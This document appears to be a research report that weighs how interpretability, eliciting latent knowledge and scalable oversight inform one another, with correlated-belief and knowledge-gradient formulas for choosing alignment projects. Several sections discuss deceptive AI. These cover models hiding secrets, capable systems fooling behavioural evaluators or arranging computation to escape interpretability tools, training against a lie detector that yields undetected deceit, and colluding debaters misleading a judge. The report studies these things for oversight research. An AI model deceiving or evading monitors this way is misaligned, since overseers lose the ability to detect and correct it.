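If the tool supplies 0.02 nats, it can improve accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 points. A true gain of 5 points requires at least 2 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a coin flip. The bound does not limit very informative tools. At 0.5 nats it allows a gain of 50 points, which is already the maximum because an auditor who guesses at random is right half the time.

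Information from an interpretability tool does not always make an auditor's predictions more accurate. Suppose an auditor is 75% sure that the model will say yes, and the tool's output moves this to 70% or 80% with equal chance. The output carries about 0.007 nats of information about the answer, so the bound would allow accuracy to rise by nearly 6 percentage points. The actual gain is zero, because the auditor guesses yes in both cases.

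The bound limits how much a tool can add to what the auditor already knows, which includes the model's stated reasons. If those reasons determine the decision, the transfer is zero, even if the tool reads the model perfectly. The same tool can help a lot when a model hides its reasons, so interpretability has the most to offer ELK in the cases where ELK is hard.

A funder can't reliably infer the ceiling from the results table, because the formula compares the best possible predictors and the auditor in the experiment was not one of them. Without explanations, the vote among decision trees used the same ten decisions and scored 2.1 points higher than the language models. Some of the gain from relevance patching may therefore have come from helping the auditor use evidence it already had. A better auditor might also have got more out of the tools.

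### A result that assumes its answer

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. It combines several interpretability tools into one procedure for extracting what a model knows, and claims an average accuracy of 84.7%, against 78.5% for contrast-consistent search, an older method that looks in a model's internal states for something that separates statements from their negations. This result deserves almost no weight, though taken at face value it would be the best evidence that interpretability tools transfer to ELK.

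The procedure needs researchers to supply the correct answer at every step, which is a problem for ELK because ELK concerns questions that overseers can't answer. For each question, the procedure compares the model's internal state when the correct answer follows the question with its state when a wrong answer does, and keeps the SAE features that differ most. It picks the layer where substituting the correct answer's internal state does most to make the model give that answer. It then amplifies the features that make the correct answer more probable, and the intervention counts as a success if the model now gives that answer.

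Park and colleagues do not report an obvious check, which is to run the procedure with a wrong answer in place of the right one. If the push worked just as well, its success would not be evidence of what the model knew. The comparison is also uneven, because the procedure uses the right answer to the question being tested, while one of the baselines, a probe trained on labelled answers to other questions, does not.

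The data raise further doubts. The largest gains, almost 14 points over contrast-consistent search, come from a collection of 400 scenarios about deceptive alignment. Park and colleagues mention the earlier work that inspired these scenarios, but not who wrote them, how the right answers were determined, or how the models came to be hiding something. Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. The six results in their main table average 83.4% for their method and 74.0% for contrast-consistent search, and neither average matches the headline figures. They report that false positives fell by 34% compared with direct probing, but a fall from 28.4% to 12.7% is a 55% reduction. These errors understate the method's advantage, so they don't suggest exaggeration, but they make it harder to trust the numbers that nobody can check.

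### Looking inside is not a guarantee

People often argue that interpretability is the only dependable way to catch a deceptive AI, because a sufficiently capable system could say whatever its overseers wanted to hear, but faking its own computation would be much harder. The point about behaviour is sound. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version of it theoretically, modelling each evaluator by the inputs that evaluator cannot tell apart. A model that exactly imitates a weaker one will get past any evaluator who sees only its behaviour.

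But the argument applies a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability, which has serious problems of its own. The tools for separating the concepts that share a network's neurons make errors and miss some concepts. Nobody has an independent record of what a large model is computing, so researchers cannot check their explanations against one as Zhong and colleagues could. Models also seem to have many special-case rules and half-learned habits alongside tidy mechanisms. A capable system might also learn to arrange its computation so that current tools don't detect it.

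The hardest task is to show that something is absent. An auditor who finds a mechanism for deception has learned something definite, but one who finds none may have looked in the wrong place. It is unclear whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the network would be enough to rule out such a mechanism. Probes have the same limit in Mahran's theory. If a probe gives the same reading for two different internal states, it cannot establish that the model fails to distinguish them.

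This is a forecast about systems far more capable than today's, and experiments with planted secrets cannot settle it. A breakthrough could overturn it, perhaps one made by AI systems that do interpretability research. Still, gains of 3 to 5 points in a favourable test fall far short of a safeguard that works 99.9% of the time.

A tool can be unreliable and still be worth having if it catches some of the models that behavioural tests miss. Mahran proves a similar condition for monitors, showing that adding one sharpens an evaluation only if it separates two inputs that the existing monitors together fail to distinguish. However, people may trust the probe too much. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

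The pessimistic forecast makes a very high payoff less likely for both interpretability and white-box ELK, because both depend on reading a network reliably. It gives the funder little reason to switch to black-box methods, since a model that is good at deception threatens those too.

### Giving the overseer a view inside

An overseer could use interpretability probes, which take little compute, to screen everything a deployed model does and pass suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive check, such as a second model that reads the first one's reasoning. Before release, researchers might alter a model's internal states so that it no longer recognises that it is being tested, and then see whether it still behaves well. When a model does something strange, such as putting a security hole in important code, an interpretability tool might suggest explanations that the overseer can verify by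 other means. In a debate, the judge might see a lie detector's reading for each debater.

All these uses apply the tool to check a model, but a developer could also train the model on the tool's readings. If the developer penalises the model whenever the tool detects deceit, the model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way that the tool misses. The tool would detect no deceit in either case, so a clean reading would no longer be evidence of honesty. Kirk and colleagues worried that such training would make models better at deceit. Even if it made them honest, the developer could not confirm this without another tool that was not used in training.

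The closest experiment to a test of an overseer with internal signals is by Cywiński and colleagues, because their auditors were smaller than the models they audited. A model with 4 billion parameters audited one with 9 billion, and a model with 8 billion audited one with 70 billion. Raw tool output often overwhelmed these auditors. They did badly with descriptions of more than 50 SAE features at once, so the researchers had to split the job into stages, starting with filtering out irrelevant material. Lists of words helped more than descriptions of features. Ambiguous readings could hurt the auditors' performance, as when one tool kept returning female words for a model that treated its user as a man. A tool that helps a human expert may therefore need substantial adaptation before a weak overseer can use it. The experiment by Zhong and colleagues is less relevant here because GPT-5.1 is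 far more capable than the small models it audited.

Research on debate has mostly developed without interpretability. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists iterated amplification, self-critique, reward modelling and market-making among the alternatives to debate, and its descriptions of them do not mention internal states. Judges worked only from the transcript in the debates that Engels and colleagues ran and in two experiments from 2026. The 2026 experiments give some idea of what a judge might gain from more information.

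In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. Compared with consultancy, adding the critic raised the judge's score (macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers) by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and the rebuttals added nothing measurable. The paper acknowledges that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

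*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both people and AI models as judges. The 507 human judgements were on unfamiliar scientific topics such as mirror life, and about half the judges began with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but consultancy did not help. The results for AI judges were mixed. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

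Judges clearly have room for improvement, and a lie detector would be one way to help them. If *V* is the debaters' speeches and *Y* is whether the answer is correct, the bound from *Pando* implies that the detector can help only as far as it gives the judge information that the speeches do not contain. With a strong, honest critic, that may be very little. The best case for internal signals is when both debaters collaborate to deceive the judge, which Engels and colleagues name as a limitation of their debates. The transcript would then be misleading, and *Pando*'s tools were most useful when the model's own account was misleading. But a judge who stops checking as soon as a critic speaks might also trust a detector's reading without checking it. None of these debate experiments gave the judge any internal signal, so the benefit of a detector remains plausible but unproven.

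### What other agendas have done for interpretability

ELK research has already helped interpretability by producing test models with known secrets. Cywiński and colleagues released their models as a public benchmark, so other researchers can now check whether a new tool recovers a secret or merely produces a plausible story. This spillover is modest because the models make tools easier to evaluate but don't improve the tools themselves.

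The argument that scalable oversight would help interpretability is mostly that interpretability needs the help. Language models now write many of the descriptions of what SAE features represent, and Cywiński and colleagues found that how useful these descriptions were depended heavily on their quality. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, far more than anyone could check by hand. In *Pando*, the research agent that tried to improve the auditor could score its own ideas only because the rules had been planted and the right answers were therefore known. Nobody has those answers for an ordinary model, so judging whether an explanation is correct becomes an oversight problem.

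Having a judge assess an answer with the help of one critique takes few resources and might work for checking explanations of neural networks. So far, though, the evidence for this setup comes from code and logic puzzles, where a computer can check the answers. The setup also requires the critic to be better than the judge at spotting errors, and it is not yet known whether any critic can do this for explanations of neural networks.

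### How strong each link is

The grades below rate the evidence for each link, not the size of the link. They are judgements, and a funder would need to convert them into correlations before using them in calculations.

| Link | Grade | Main reason | What would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and white-box ELK both depend on readable knowledge | Strong for present models | The logit lens and SAEs found planted secrets in secret-keeping models | Failure on secrets that arose in ordinary training |
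| Interpretability tools raise the payoff of ELK | Weak | The gains are a few points, and good questioning often does better | A tool that succeeds on a model that no questioning can crack |
| ELK research provides test models for interpretability | Strong, but modest in effect | Researchers have released models with known secrets | Evidence that planted secrets are misleadingly easy to read |
| Interpretability tools raise the payoff of scalable oversight | Weak for small auditors, untested for debate | Small auditors gained from some tools, while the debate judges saw only text | A debate in which some judges see internal signals |
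| Scalable oversight helps interpretability | Untested | The need is clear, but the successes are in checkable tasks | A critic that reliably finds errors in explanations of a network |

The missing debate experiment would take few resources. Researchers could take recorded debates, show some judges a probe's reading for each speaker, and show other judges readings from a different debate. If both groups judged equally well, the probe would have added nothing. If judges given the wrong readings did worse than judges given none, they would be trusting the probe too much.

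## How a result in one agenda changes the estimate for another

A funder who accepts that interpretability and white-box ELK share an unknown still has to decide how much a good interpretability result should raise the estimate for ELK. The earlier example with readable representations required listing only two possible states of the world, but the list becomes unmanageable with dozens of agendas and several shared unknowns. Operations researchers, who study decisions mathematically, often replace it with a multivariate normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several quantities that may vary together.

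### The model and a running example

The funder has to supply three sets of numbers:

- a mean *μ*<sub>*j*</sub> for each agenda *j*, which is the current estimate of its payoff;
- a covariance matrix *C*, whose diagonal entries *C*<sub>*jj*</sub> are the variances of the payoffs and whose other entries *C*<sub>*ij*</sub> are the covariances (the correlation between two payoffs multiplied by both standard deviations);
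- a noise variance *λ*<sub>*x*</sub> for each kind of project, which measures how far a result tends to fall from the true payoff of agenda *x*.

The textbook *Optimal Learning* (Powell and Ryzhov, 2018) gives everyday examples of covariance. A basketball coach who sees five players score more than expected should think better of a line-up that includes three of them. A doctor who gets a good response from one combination of diabetes drugs should expect more from other combinations that share some of those drugs.

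Suppose the funder's estimates are 2 for interpretability, 5 for ELK and 5 for scalable oversight, each with a standard deviation of 2. The correlation is 0.6 between interpretability and ELK, 0.1 between interpretability and oversight, and 0 between ELK and oversight. The noise variance is 1 for an interpretability project and 21 for a project on either of the others. All these numbers are an illustration, and no study supports any of them. Every variance is 4, so each covariance is 4 times the correlation:

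| Covariance | Interpretability | ELK | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| ELK | 2.4 | 4 | 0 |
| Oversight | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |

An interpretability result usually falls within about 1 point of the true payoff, but an ELK result can easily miss by 4 or 5, perhaps because a short ELK project can fail for many reasons unrelated to how promising the agenda is.

### The updating formulas

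Now the funder runs a project on agenda *x* and gets the result *y*. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik (2009) use two formulas to revise beliefs about every agenda at once. One gives the new estimate for each agenda *j*:

*μ*′<sub>*j*</sub> = *μ*<sub>*j*</sub> + *C*<sub>*jx*</sub> × (*y* − *μ*<sub>*x*</sub>) / (*λ*<sub>*x*</sub> + *C*<sub>*xx*</sub>)

The other gives the new covariance for each pair *i* and *j*, or the new variance when *i* and *j* are the same agenda:

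*C*′<sub>*ij*</sub> = *C*<sub>*ij*</sub> − *C*<sub>*ix*</sub> × *C*<sub>*jx*</sub> / (*λ*<sub>*x*</sub> + *C*<sub>*xx*</sub>)

The surprise, *y* − *μ*<sub>*x*</sub>, is the gap between the result and what the funder expected. The denominator is the variance of the result before anyone sees it, which combines uncertainty about the payoff with the noise of the project. Dividing *C*<sub>*jx*</sub> by this variance gives the number of points the estimate for *j* should move for each point of surprise. This ratio is the slope of the line that best predicts the payoff of *j* from the result on *x*.

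Suppose an interpretability project gives a result of 5. The surprise is 3 and the denominator is 1 + 4 = 5, so the slopes are 0.8 for interpretability, 0.48 for ELK and 0.08 for oversight. The estimates become:

- interpretability: 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4
- ELK: 5 + 0.48 × 3 = 6.44
- oversight: 5 + 0.08 × 3 = 5.24

Averaging the prior and the result, weighted by precision (one divided by the variance), gives the same interpretability figure. The prior estimate of 2 has a precision of 1/4 and the result of 5 has a precision of 1, so the weighted average is (2 × 1/4 + 5 × 1) / 1.25 = 4.4.

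The variance falls from 4 to 0.8 for interpretability, from 4 to 2.85 for ELK and from 4 to 3.97 for oversight. The project removes 80% of the variance for its own agenda. For any other agenda, it removes 80% multiplied by the square of the correlation. For ELK, this is 80% × 0.36, or 29%. The funder therefore learns very little about weakly correlated agendas. At a correlation of 0.1, the project removes less than 1% of the variance. Even a perfectly accurate interpretability project would remove only 36% of the variance for ELK.

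In this example, an ELK project would still teach the funder less about ELK than an interpretability project would, because the ELK project is so noisy. It would cut the variance only to 3.36, and the funder would need more than two ELK projects to match one interpretability project. This conclusion depends on the assumed noise. If ELK projects also had a noise variance of 1, one of them would cut the variance to 0.8.

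The result weakens the link between interpretability and ELK. Their covariance is now 0.48, and their correlation has dropped from 0.6 to 0.32. A second interpretability project would move the ELK estimate by only 0.27 points for each point of surprise. The covariance between ELK and oversight also changes, from zero to −0.19, because both payoffs tend to rise with interpretability's, which the funder now knows fairly well. A higher ELK payoff would account for more of interpretability's payoff, so the funder would expect a lower payoff from oversight.

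The formula for covariances does not include the result *y*, so the funder can work out before a project starts how much uncertainty it will remove. A disappointing result removes exactly as much as an encouraging one. This is a property of the normal distribution that research often lacks. In the earlier example of training a reporter, a success was rarer than a disappointment and moved the estimates further. A normal distribution can't represent this, and it also gives every agenda some chance of a negative payoff (about 16% for interpretability here). It suits payoffs that vary by degrees better than payoffs that are close to all or nothing.

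### Poor results and negative correlations

The table shows the estimates after three versions of the interpretability project. In the last column, the correlation between interpretability and ELK is −0.6 instead of 0.6.

| Agenda | Estimate before | After a result of 5 | After a result of 0 | After a result of 5, with correlation −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2.00 | 4.40 | 0.40 | 4.40 |
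| ELK | 5.00 | 6.44 | 4.04 | 3.56 |
| Oversight | 5.00 | 5.24 | 4.84 | 5.24 |

A result of 0 is 2 points below expectations, so every estimate falls, and ELK's falls far more than oversight's. Those two estimates started equal, so any result above 2 puts ELK ahead and any result below 2 puts oversight ahead, even though the project studied neither agenda. The knowledge gradient measures the value of such a tie-breaker.

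If the correlation is negative, a better-than-expected result in interpretability lowers the funder's estimate for ELK. The variance for ELK still falls to 2.85, as it would with a positive correlation of the same size, because the formula squares the covariance.

Negative correlations between real agendas are probably less common than positive ones, but they can arise when two agendas depend on opposite answers to the same question. Representation engineering fits the way developers train models today, while Scientist AI needs a new architecture. If the funder does not know whether developers will keep their present methods, evidence that they will should raise the estimate for representation engineering and lower it for Scientist AI. Other unknowns, such as how soon dangerous systems arrive, affect both agendas in the same direction, so the sign of the overall correlation is hard to guess.

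### Where the correlations come from

Nobody appears to have published a correlation matrix for alignment agendas. The nearest thing is Dung and Mai's table of techniques and failure conditions. A funder can turn a count of shared failure conditions into a correlation only by adding some judgements.

Suppose condition *k* holds with probability *p*<sub>*k*</sub>, and that it would reduce the payoff of agenda *i* by *d*<sub>*ik*</sub> points. If the conditions are independent of one another, the covariance between agendas *i* and *j* is

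*C*<sub>*ij*</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *d*<sub>*ik*</sub> × *d*<sub>*jk*</sub> × *p*<sub>*k*</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Suppose each condition, if it holds, lowers each agenda's payoff by 2 points. Two agendas that share a single condition with a 50% chance of holding have a covariance of 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1. Two agendas that share five independent conditions, each with a 5% chance, have a slightly lower covariance of 5 × 2 × 2 × 0.0475 = 0.95. A condition that is certain to hold adds nothing to the covariance, because the funder has already allowed for it in both estimates.

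In the readable-representations example, interpretability and white-box ELK each lost 6 points if representations were unreadable. The chance of that was 50%, so the formula gives a covariance of 6 × 6 × 0.25 = 9. Each variance was also 9 because the example had no other source of uncertainty, so the correlation was 1. If each payoff had an additional variance of 6 from causes of its own, the correlation would be 9/15, or 0.6.

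Dung and Mai separate general failure conditions from specific ones, which threaten only a narrow family of similar techniques. Their example is debate, which fails if persuading people of truths is no easier than persuading them of falsehoods. A condition that affects only one agenda adds to that agenda's variance but not to any covariance, so it lowers that agenda's correlation with the others. A table of general conditions therefore makes agendas look more correlated than they are. But some general conditions probably occur together. An AI that became deceptive early in training might also be more willing to collude, in which case the formula would understate the covariance between a technique vulnerable to deception and one vulnerable to collusion.

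For 70 agendas and 7 conditions, the funder would need 490 losses and 7 probabilities. This is a lot of guesswork, but specifying each correlation separately would take 2,415 numbers, and they might contradict one another. For example, if interpretability has a correlation of 0.9 with both ELK and oversight, the correlation between ELK and oversight has to be at least 0.62. Someone who judged the pairs one at a time, as in some methods for collecting expert opinion, could easily choose a lower number without noticing the contradiction.

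#### Families of agendas

Grouping agendas into families takes much less work, because the funder only has to choose the families and one correlation for each. In the simplest version, each agenda's payoff is the sum of a part that the whole family shares and a part of its own. If the shared part has variance 2.4 and each agenda's own part has variance 1.6, the payoffs of any two agendas in the family have a correlation of 2.4/(2.4 + 1.6), or 0.6. The payoffs of agendas in different families have a correlation of 0.

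*Hierarchical Knowledge-Gradient for Sequential Sampling* (Mes, Powell and Frazier, 2009) avoids stating a covariance matrix by sorting options into groups, and those groups into larger groups, and averaging the results at every level. The estimate for an option is a weighted average of its own results, its group's results and so on upwards. A broader group's average is less noisy because it includes more results, but it may be wrong for a particular member. The weight on level *g* is therefore proportional to 1/(*σ*<sub>*g*</sub><sup>2</sup> + *δ*<sub>*g*</sub><sup>2</sup>), where *σ*<sub>*g*</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance of the group's average and *δ*<sub>*g*</sub> is the gap between that average and the option's own.

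Suppose an agenda's own results average 6, with a variance of 4, and its family's results average 5, with a variance of 1. The agenda's average is weighted by 1 divided by its variance, or 1/4. The family's average is weighted by 1 divided by the sum of its variance and the square of the gap between the two averages. The gap is 1, so the family's weight is 1/2, and the estimate is one third of 6 plus two thirds of 5, or 5.33. If the family average were 2 instead, the gap would be 4 and the family's share of the weight would fall from 67% to 19%. The estimate for an agenda with no results of its own comes entirely from the groups it belongs to.

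Mes and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with 128 options and up to about 200 measurements. It consistently beat choosing options at random, and it beat a rule that ignored the links between options except in some late stages with little noise. As expected, a rule given the true covariances did best, but a real decision-maker would seldom have them. On a transport problem with 2,725 possible types of driver assignment, the method found the best one within 1,200 measurements in every run.

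These results show that rough groupings can recover much of the benefit of a covariance matrix when measurements are plentiful. An alignment funder might have ten results instead of a thousand, and would then be estimating the weights from very little data. The method also treats the averages at different levels as independent, although each result contributes to all of them. It can't express a negative correlation, because a good result for one member of a group can only raise the estimates for the others.

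The grouping of agendas may be wrong. Debate and iterated amplification are both called scalable oversight, but they have little in common in the table of failure conditions. A funder might do better to group agendas by what they depend on, such as access to readable internal states, than by the names researchers give them.

#### Past results

In principle, data could replace all this judgement. Powell and Ryzhov describe empirical Bayes, a method that uses a small sample of measurements to set the initial beliefs. Here the sample would consist of the same exploratory projects that the funder wants help choosing.

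The correlation is also hard to estimate because interpretability and ELK each have only one true payoff. By running more projects in both agendas, a funder would learn what those payoffs are, but almost nothing about how correlated their uncertainties about them should be. To estimate that, the funder would need many comparable pairs of agendas with known payoffs, perhaps from other fields, since no one has measured the final payoff of any alignment agenda. If ten such pairs had an observed correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89. With a hundred pairs and the same observed correlation, it would run from about 0.46 to 0.71.

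Correlations between raw results would understate the correlations between payoffs, because results are noisy. In the running example, the payoffs of interpretability and ELK have a correlation of 0.6, but single results from each would have a correlation of only 0.21. Shared errors, however, can make payoffs look more correlated than they are. If several teams had tested white-box tools on the flawed early models of Cywiński and colleagues, their results would have agreed for a reason unrelated to the payoffs. A funder using the updating formulas, which assume that each project's error is independent, would have counted one mistake several times.

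### What a wrong correlation does

The funder will probably get the correlations wrong, so the table shows how assuming different correlations between interpretability and ELK affects the ELK estimate. The "actual error" columns give the average squared error of that estimate over many possible payoffs and results. If the model is right, the funder's reported variance should match this error.

| Assumed correlation | ELK estimate after a result of 5 | Variance the funder reports | Actual error if the true correlation is 0.6 | Actual error if it is 0 |
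|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 5.72 | 3.71 | 3.14 | 4.29 |
| 0.6 | 6.44 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 5.15 |
| 0.9 | 7.16 | 1.41 | 3.14 | 6.59 |

Assuming a correlation of 0.9 when the true value is 0.6 still gives a better estimate than ignoring the interpretability result, but it makes the funder overconfident. The funder reports a variance of 1.41 when the actual mean squared error is 3.14, and might stop investigating ELK too early. Assuming 0.6 when the true correlation is 0 gives a worse estimate than ignoring the result, because the funder adjusts the ELK estimate using a result that contains no information about ELK.

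The extra error is the squared mistake in the covariance divided by *λ*<sub>*x*</sub> + *C*<sub>*xx*</sub>. An assumed correlation therefore improves the estimate if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true value. This makes a cautious figure fairly safe, since assuming 0.3 helps whenever the true correlation is above 0.15. A funder who thinks 0 and 0.6 are equally likely does best by assuming 0.3, which gives an average error of 3.71, compared with 4.00 for either 0 or 0.6.

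Direct evidence about ELK would correct the mistake slowly. Each ELK project has a noise variance of 21, so a funder who wrongly reports a variance of 2.85 would need eight projects before their combined results outweighed the mistaken estimate.

### When a project changes the payoffs

The model also assumes that the true payoffs stay fixed while the funder learns about them. Tool transfer violates this assumption. Powell and Ryzhov note that the updated estimate, averaged over all the results a project might give, equals the current estimate. In the running example, the ELK estimate may rise to 6.44 or fall to 4.04, but the expected estimate before the project starts is 5. A funder who expects an interpretability project to raise the ELK estimate on average must therefore expect it to produce a tool or otherwise change the payoff itself.

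Suppose the interpretability project gives a result of 0 but produces test questions that add 1 point to ELK's payoff. The formulas give 4.04 for ELK and 4.84 for oversight, so a funder who relied on them alone would choose oversight. The extra point raises ELK to 5.04, making it the better choice. If the size of the gain is uncertain, the covariance matrix must also include the gain's variance.

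Adding the gain by hand works for a single transfer of roughly known size. It is harder when every project changes several payoffs, because the order of the projects then matters. Genalti, Mussi and colleagues (2024) study such a bandit problem in *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering*. The arms are connected in a graph, and choosing an arm changes its expected payoff and those of all the arms connected to it. They compare this to advertising, where promoting one product can also increase sales of the products that go with it.

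In the "rising" version studied by Genalti and colleagues, payoffs never fall, and each gain is no larger than the last. They prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard for an arbitrary graph, even for a player who knows the graph and all the payoffs, so the worst-case computing time of every known method grows explosively with the number of arms. The problem becomes easy if the arms fall into separate groups, with every arm connected to all the others in its group and to none outside it. The best plan is then to choose one group and always pick the arm in that group with the highest current payoff.

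Alignment agendas probably don't divide into separate groups whose members all inform one another. If interpretability supplies tools to both ELK and oversight, but those two supply nothing to each other, the three are neither one such group nor separate groups. A funder choosing a sequence of ten projects from three agendas could still compare all 59,049 possibilities on a computer, but with 70 agendas there would be about 2.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

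Their model also differs from research funding because every choice earns a payoff immediately, unlike an exploratory project. Its connections are equally strong in both directions, but tool transfers need not be. The player has no prior that links the payoffs, so a good result for one arm does not make a connected arm look more promising. In the normal model, by contrast, a result can change the funder's beliefs about every agenda but never the payoffs themselves.

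A project can also lower another agenda's payoff, as a lie detector might if developers trained models against it. Genalti and colleagues study falling payoffs in a "rotting" version of the problem. Finding the best plan is again NP-hard for arbitrary graphs. They also prove that the general problem is not learnable, which roughly means that no learning rule is guaranteed to close the gap with the best plan over time.

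## The knowledge gradient: what one more project is worth

A project is worth paying for if the main investment is likely to turn out better because of it. The knowledge gradient measures this improvement. It is the expected value of the highest estimate after the project, minus the highest estimate now. For a project on agenda *x*, with *μ*′ for the estimates after the result, it is

*ν*<sub>*x*</sub> = E[max<sub>*j*</sub> *μ*′<sub>*j*</sub>] − max<sub>*j*</sub> *μ*<sub>*j*</sub>

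The knowledge gradient has the same unit as payoffs, so a project with a knowledge gradient of 0.3 adds 0.3 points, on average, to the payoff of the main investment. It is never negative, because the funder can still invest as planned whatever the result.

In the readable-representations example, an interpretability project raised the expected payoff from 5 to 5.15, so its knowledge gradient was 0.15. An ELK project had a knowledge gradient of zero, because interpretability remained the best choice whether or not the ELK project succeeded. A rule that valued information for its own sake would have given the ELK project a positive score.

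### Each estimate is a line

With correlated beliefs, one result moves several estimates, and the funder needs the expected value of the highest. The calculation is easier than it sounds. The updating formula moves each estimate in proportion to the surprise, *y* − *μ*<sub>*x*</sub>. Before the project starts, the surprise is a normal random variable with mean 0 and variance *λ*<sub>*x*</sub> + *C*<sub>*xx*</sub>, so it equals √(*λ*<sub>*x*</sub> + *C*<sub>*xx*</sub>) × *Z*, where *Z* is a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1). Substituting this into the formula gives

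*μ*′<sub>*j*</sub> = *μ*<sub>*j*</sub> + *b*<sub>*j*</sub> × *Z*, where *b*<sub>*j*</sub> = *C*<sub>*jx*</sub> / √(*λ*<sub>*x*</sub> + *C*<sub>*xx*</sub>)

Each future estimate is a straight line in *Z*. The line starts from the current estimate and its slope depends on the covariance with the agenda under study. For an interpretability project in the running example, the square root is √5, or 2.236, and the lines are:

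- interpretability: 2 + 1.789*Z*
- ELK: 5 + 1.073*Z*
- oversight: 5 + 0.179*Z*

These slopes are the earlier 0.8, 0.48 and 0.08 multiplied by 2.236, because *Z* counts the surprise in standard deviations instead of points.

Once the result is in, the funder chooses the agenda whose line is highest at that value of *Z*. Oversight is highest when *Z* is negative and ELK is highest when it is positive. Interpretability overtakes ELK only at *Z* = 4.19, which would take a result above 11.4 and has a probability of about 1 in 70,000. Choosing ELK instead of oversight gains 0.894 points (1.073 − 0.179) for each unit by which *Z* exceeds zero. A standard normal variable averages 0.399 when negative values are counted as zero, so the knowledge gradient is 0.894 × 0.399 = 0.357.

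The general formula adds up one such term for every point where the lead changes hands. Suppose the lead passes from one line to a steeper one at *Z* = *c*. On the far side of *c* from zero, the gain grows with the distance past *c*, at a rate equal to the difference between the two slopes. The average distance past *c* is *f*(−|*c*|), where

*f*(*z*) = *φ*(*z*) + *z* × *Φ*(*z*)

Here *φ* is the height of the standard bell curve and *Φ* is the probability of a value below *z*. With the leading lines numbered from the flattest to the steepest, and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> the point where line *i* + 1 takes over from line *i*,

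*ν*<sub>*x*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*b*<sub>*i*+1</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>) × *f*(−|*c*<sub>*i*</sub>|)

The function *f* falls very fast, from 0.399 at zero to 0.083 at −1, 0.0085 at −2 and 0.000007 at −4. A change of lead that requires a surprise of two standard deviations is worth about a fiftieth of one that requires no surprise.

### The calculation step by step

1. For a project on agenda *x*, compute the slope of every agenda's line.
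2. Sort the agendas from the lowest slope to the highest. If two have the same slope, keep only the one with the higher current estimate, since the other can never be ahead of it.
3. Go through the list in order. For each new line, find the point where it overtakes the last line kept. If this point is at or to the left of the point where the last line itself took the lead, the last line is never highest. Drop it and compare the new line with the one before.
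4. For each neighbouring pair that remains, multiply the difference in slopes by *f*(−|*c*|), and add up the products.
5. Do the same for every other project and choose the one with the highest total.

An ELK project shows why step 3 is necessary. Its noise variance is 21, so the square root is √25 = 5 and the lines, in order of slope, are 5 for oversight, 2 + 0.48*Z* for interpretability and 5 + 0.8*Z* for ELK. Interpretability would overtake oversight at *Z* = 6.25, but ELK overtakes interpretability at *Z* = −9.4, so interpretability is never highest. After the funder drops it, the only remaining crossing is between oversight and ELK at *Z* = 0, and the knowledge gradient is 0.8 × 0.399 = 0.319. If the funder kept the interpretability line, the sum would include terms for crossings where the highest line doesn't change. An oversight project also has a knowledge gradient of 0.319.

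Frazier, Powell and Dayanik show in the *Online Supplement to "The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs"* that no instruction in step 3 runs more than twice for each agenda, so a funder comparing 70 agendas could do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet, though filling in the covariance matrix is hard.

When beliefs are independent, only one line has a slope, and the formula reduces to *b*<sub>*x*</sub> × *f*(−gap/*b*<sub>*x*</sub>), where the gap is the distance between the estimate for agenda *x* and the best estimate among the others. Powell and Ryzhov work through a case with five options, estimated at 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. Testing the option at 24 is worth 0.573, while testing the one at 26 is worth only 0.405, because the estimate of 24 is much less certain. Testing the current leader is worth the most, 0.749, since a bad result would make the decision-maker switch to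 the runner-up.

### How the correlations change the ranking

If the funder treats the three agendas as independent, an interpretability project scores 0.035, because it can help only by showing that interpretability, now 3 points behind, deserves the main budget. With the correlations, it scores 0.357 and beats a direct project on ELK or on oversight. The table varies the correlation between interpretability and ELK and keeps everything else in the running example fixed, including the 0.1 correlation between interpretability and oversight. A direct project scores 0.319 in every row.

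| Correlation between interpretability and ELK | Value of an interpretability project |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.519 |
| 0 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 |
| 0.3 | 0.146 |
| 0.55 | 0.321 |
| 0.6 | 0.357 |
| 0.9 | 0.571 |

The ranking flips at a correlation of about 0.55. The value depends on the difference between the two slopes, so it is lowest in the 0.1 row, where interpretability is as closely linked to ELK as to oversight and a result moves both estimates by the same amount. The value is higher at −0.6 than at 0.6 because, with a negative correlation, a good interpretability result would lower the estimate for ELK while slightly raising the one for oversight.

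The flip also depends on the noise. An interpretability project scores higher than a direct ELK project only if the direct project's noise variance is above 16, which means its result typically misses the true payoff by more than 4 points. If its noise variance were 1, the same as interpretability's, the direct project would score 0.714.

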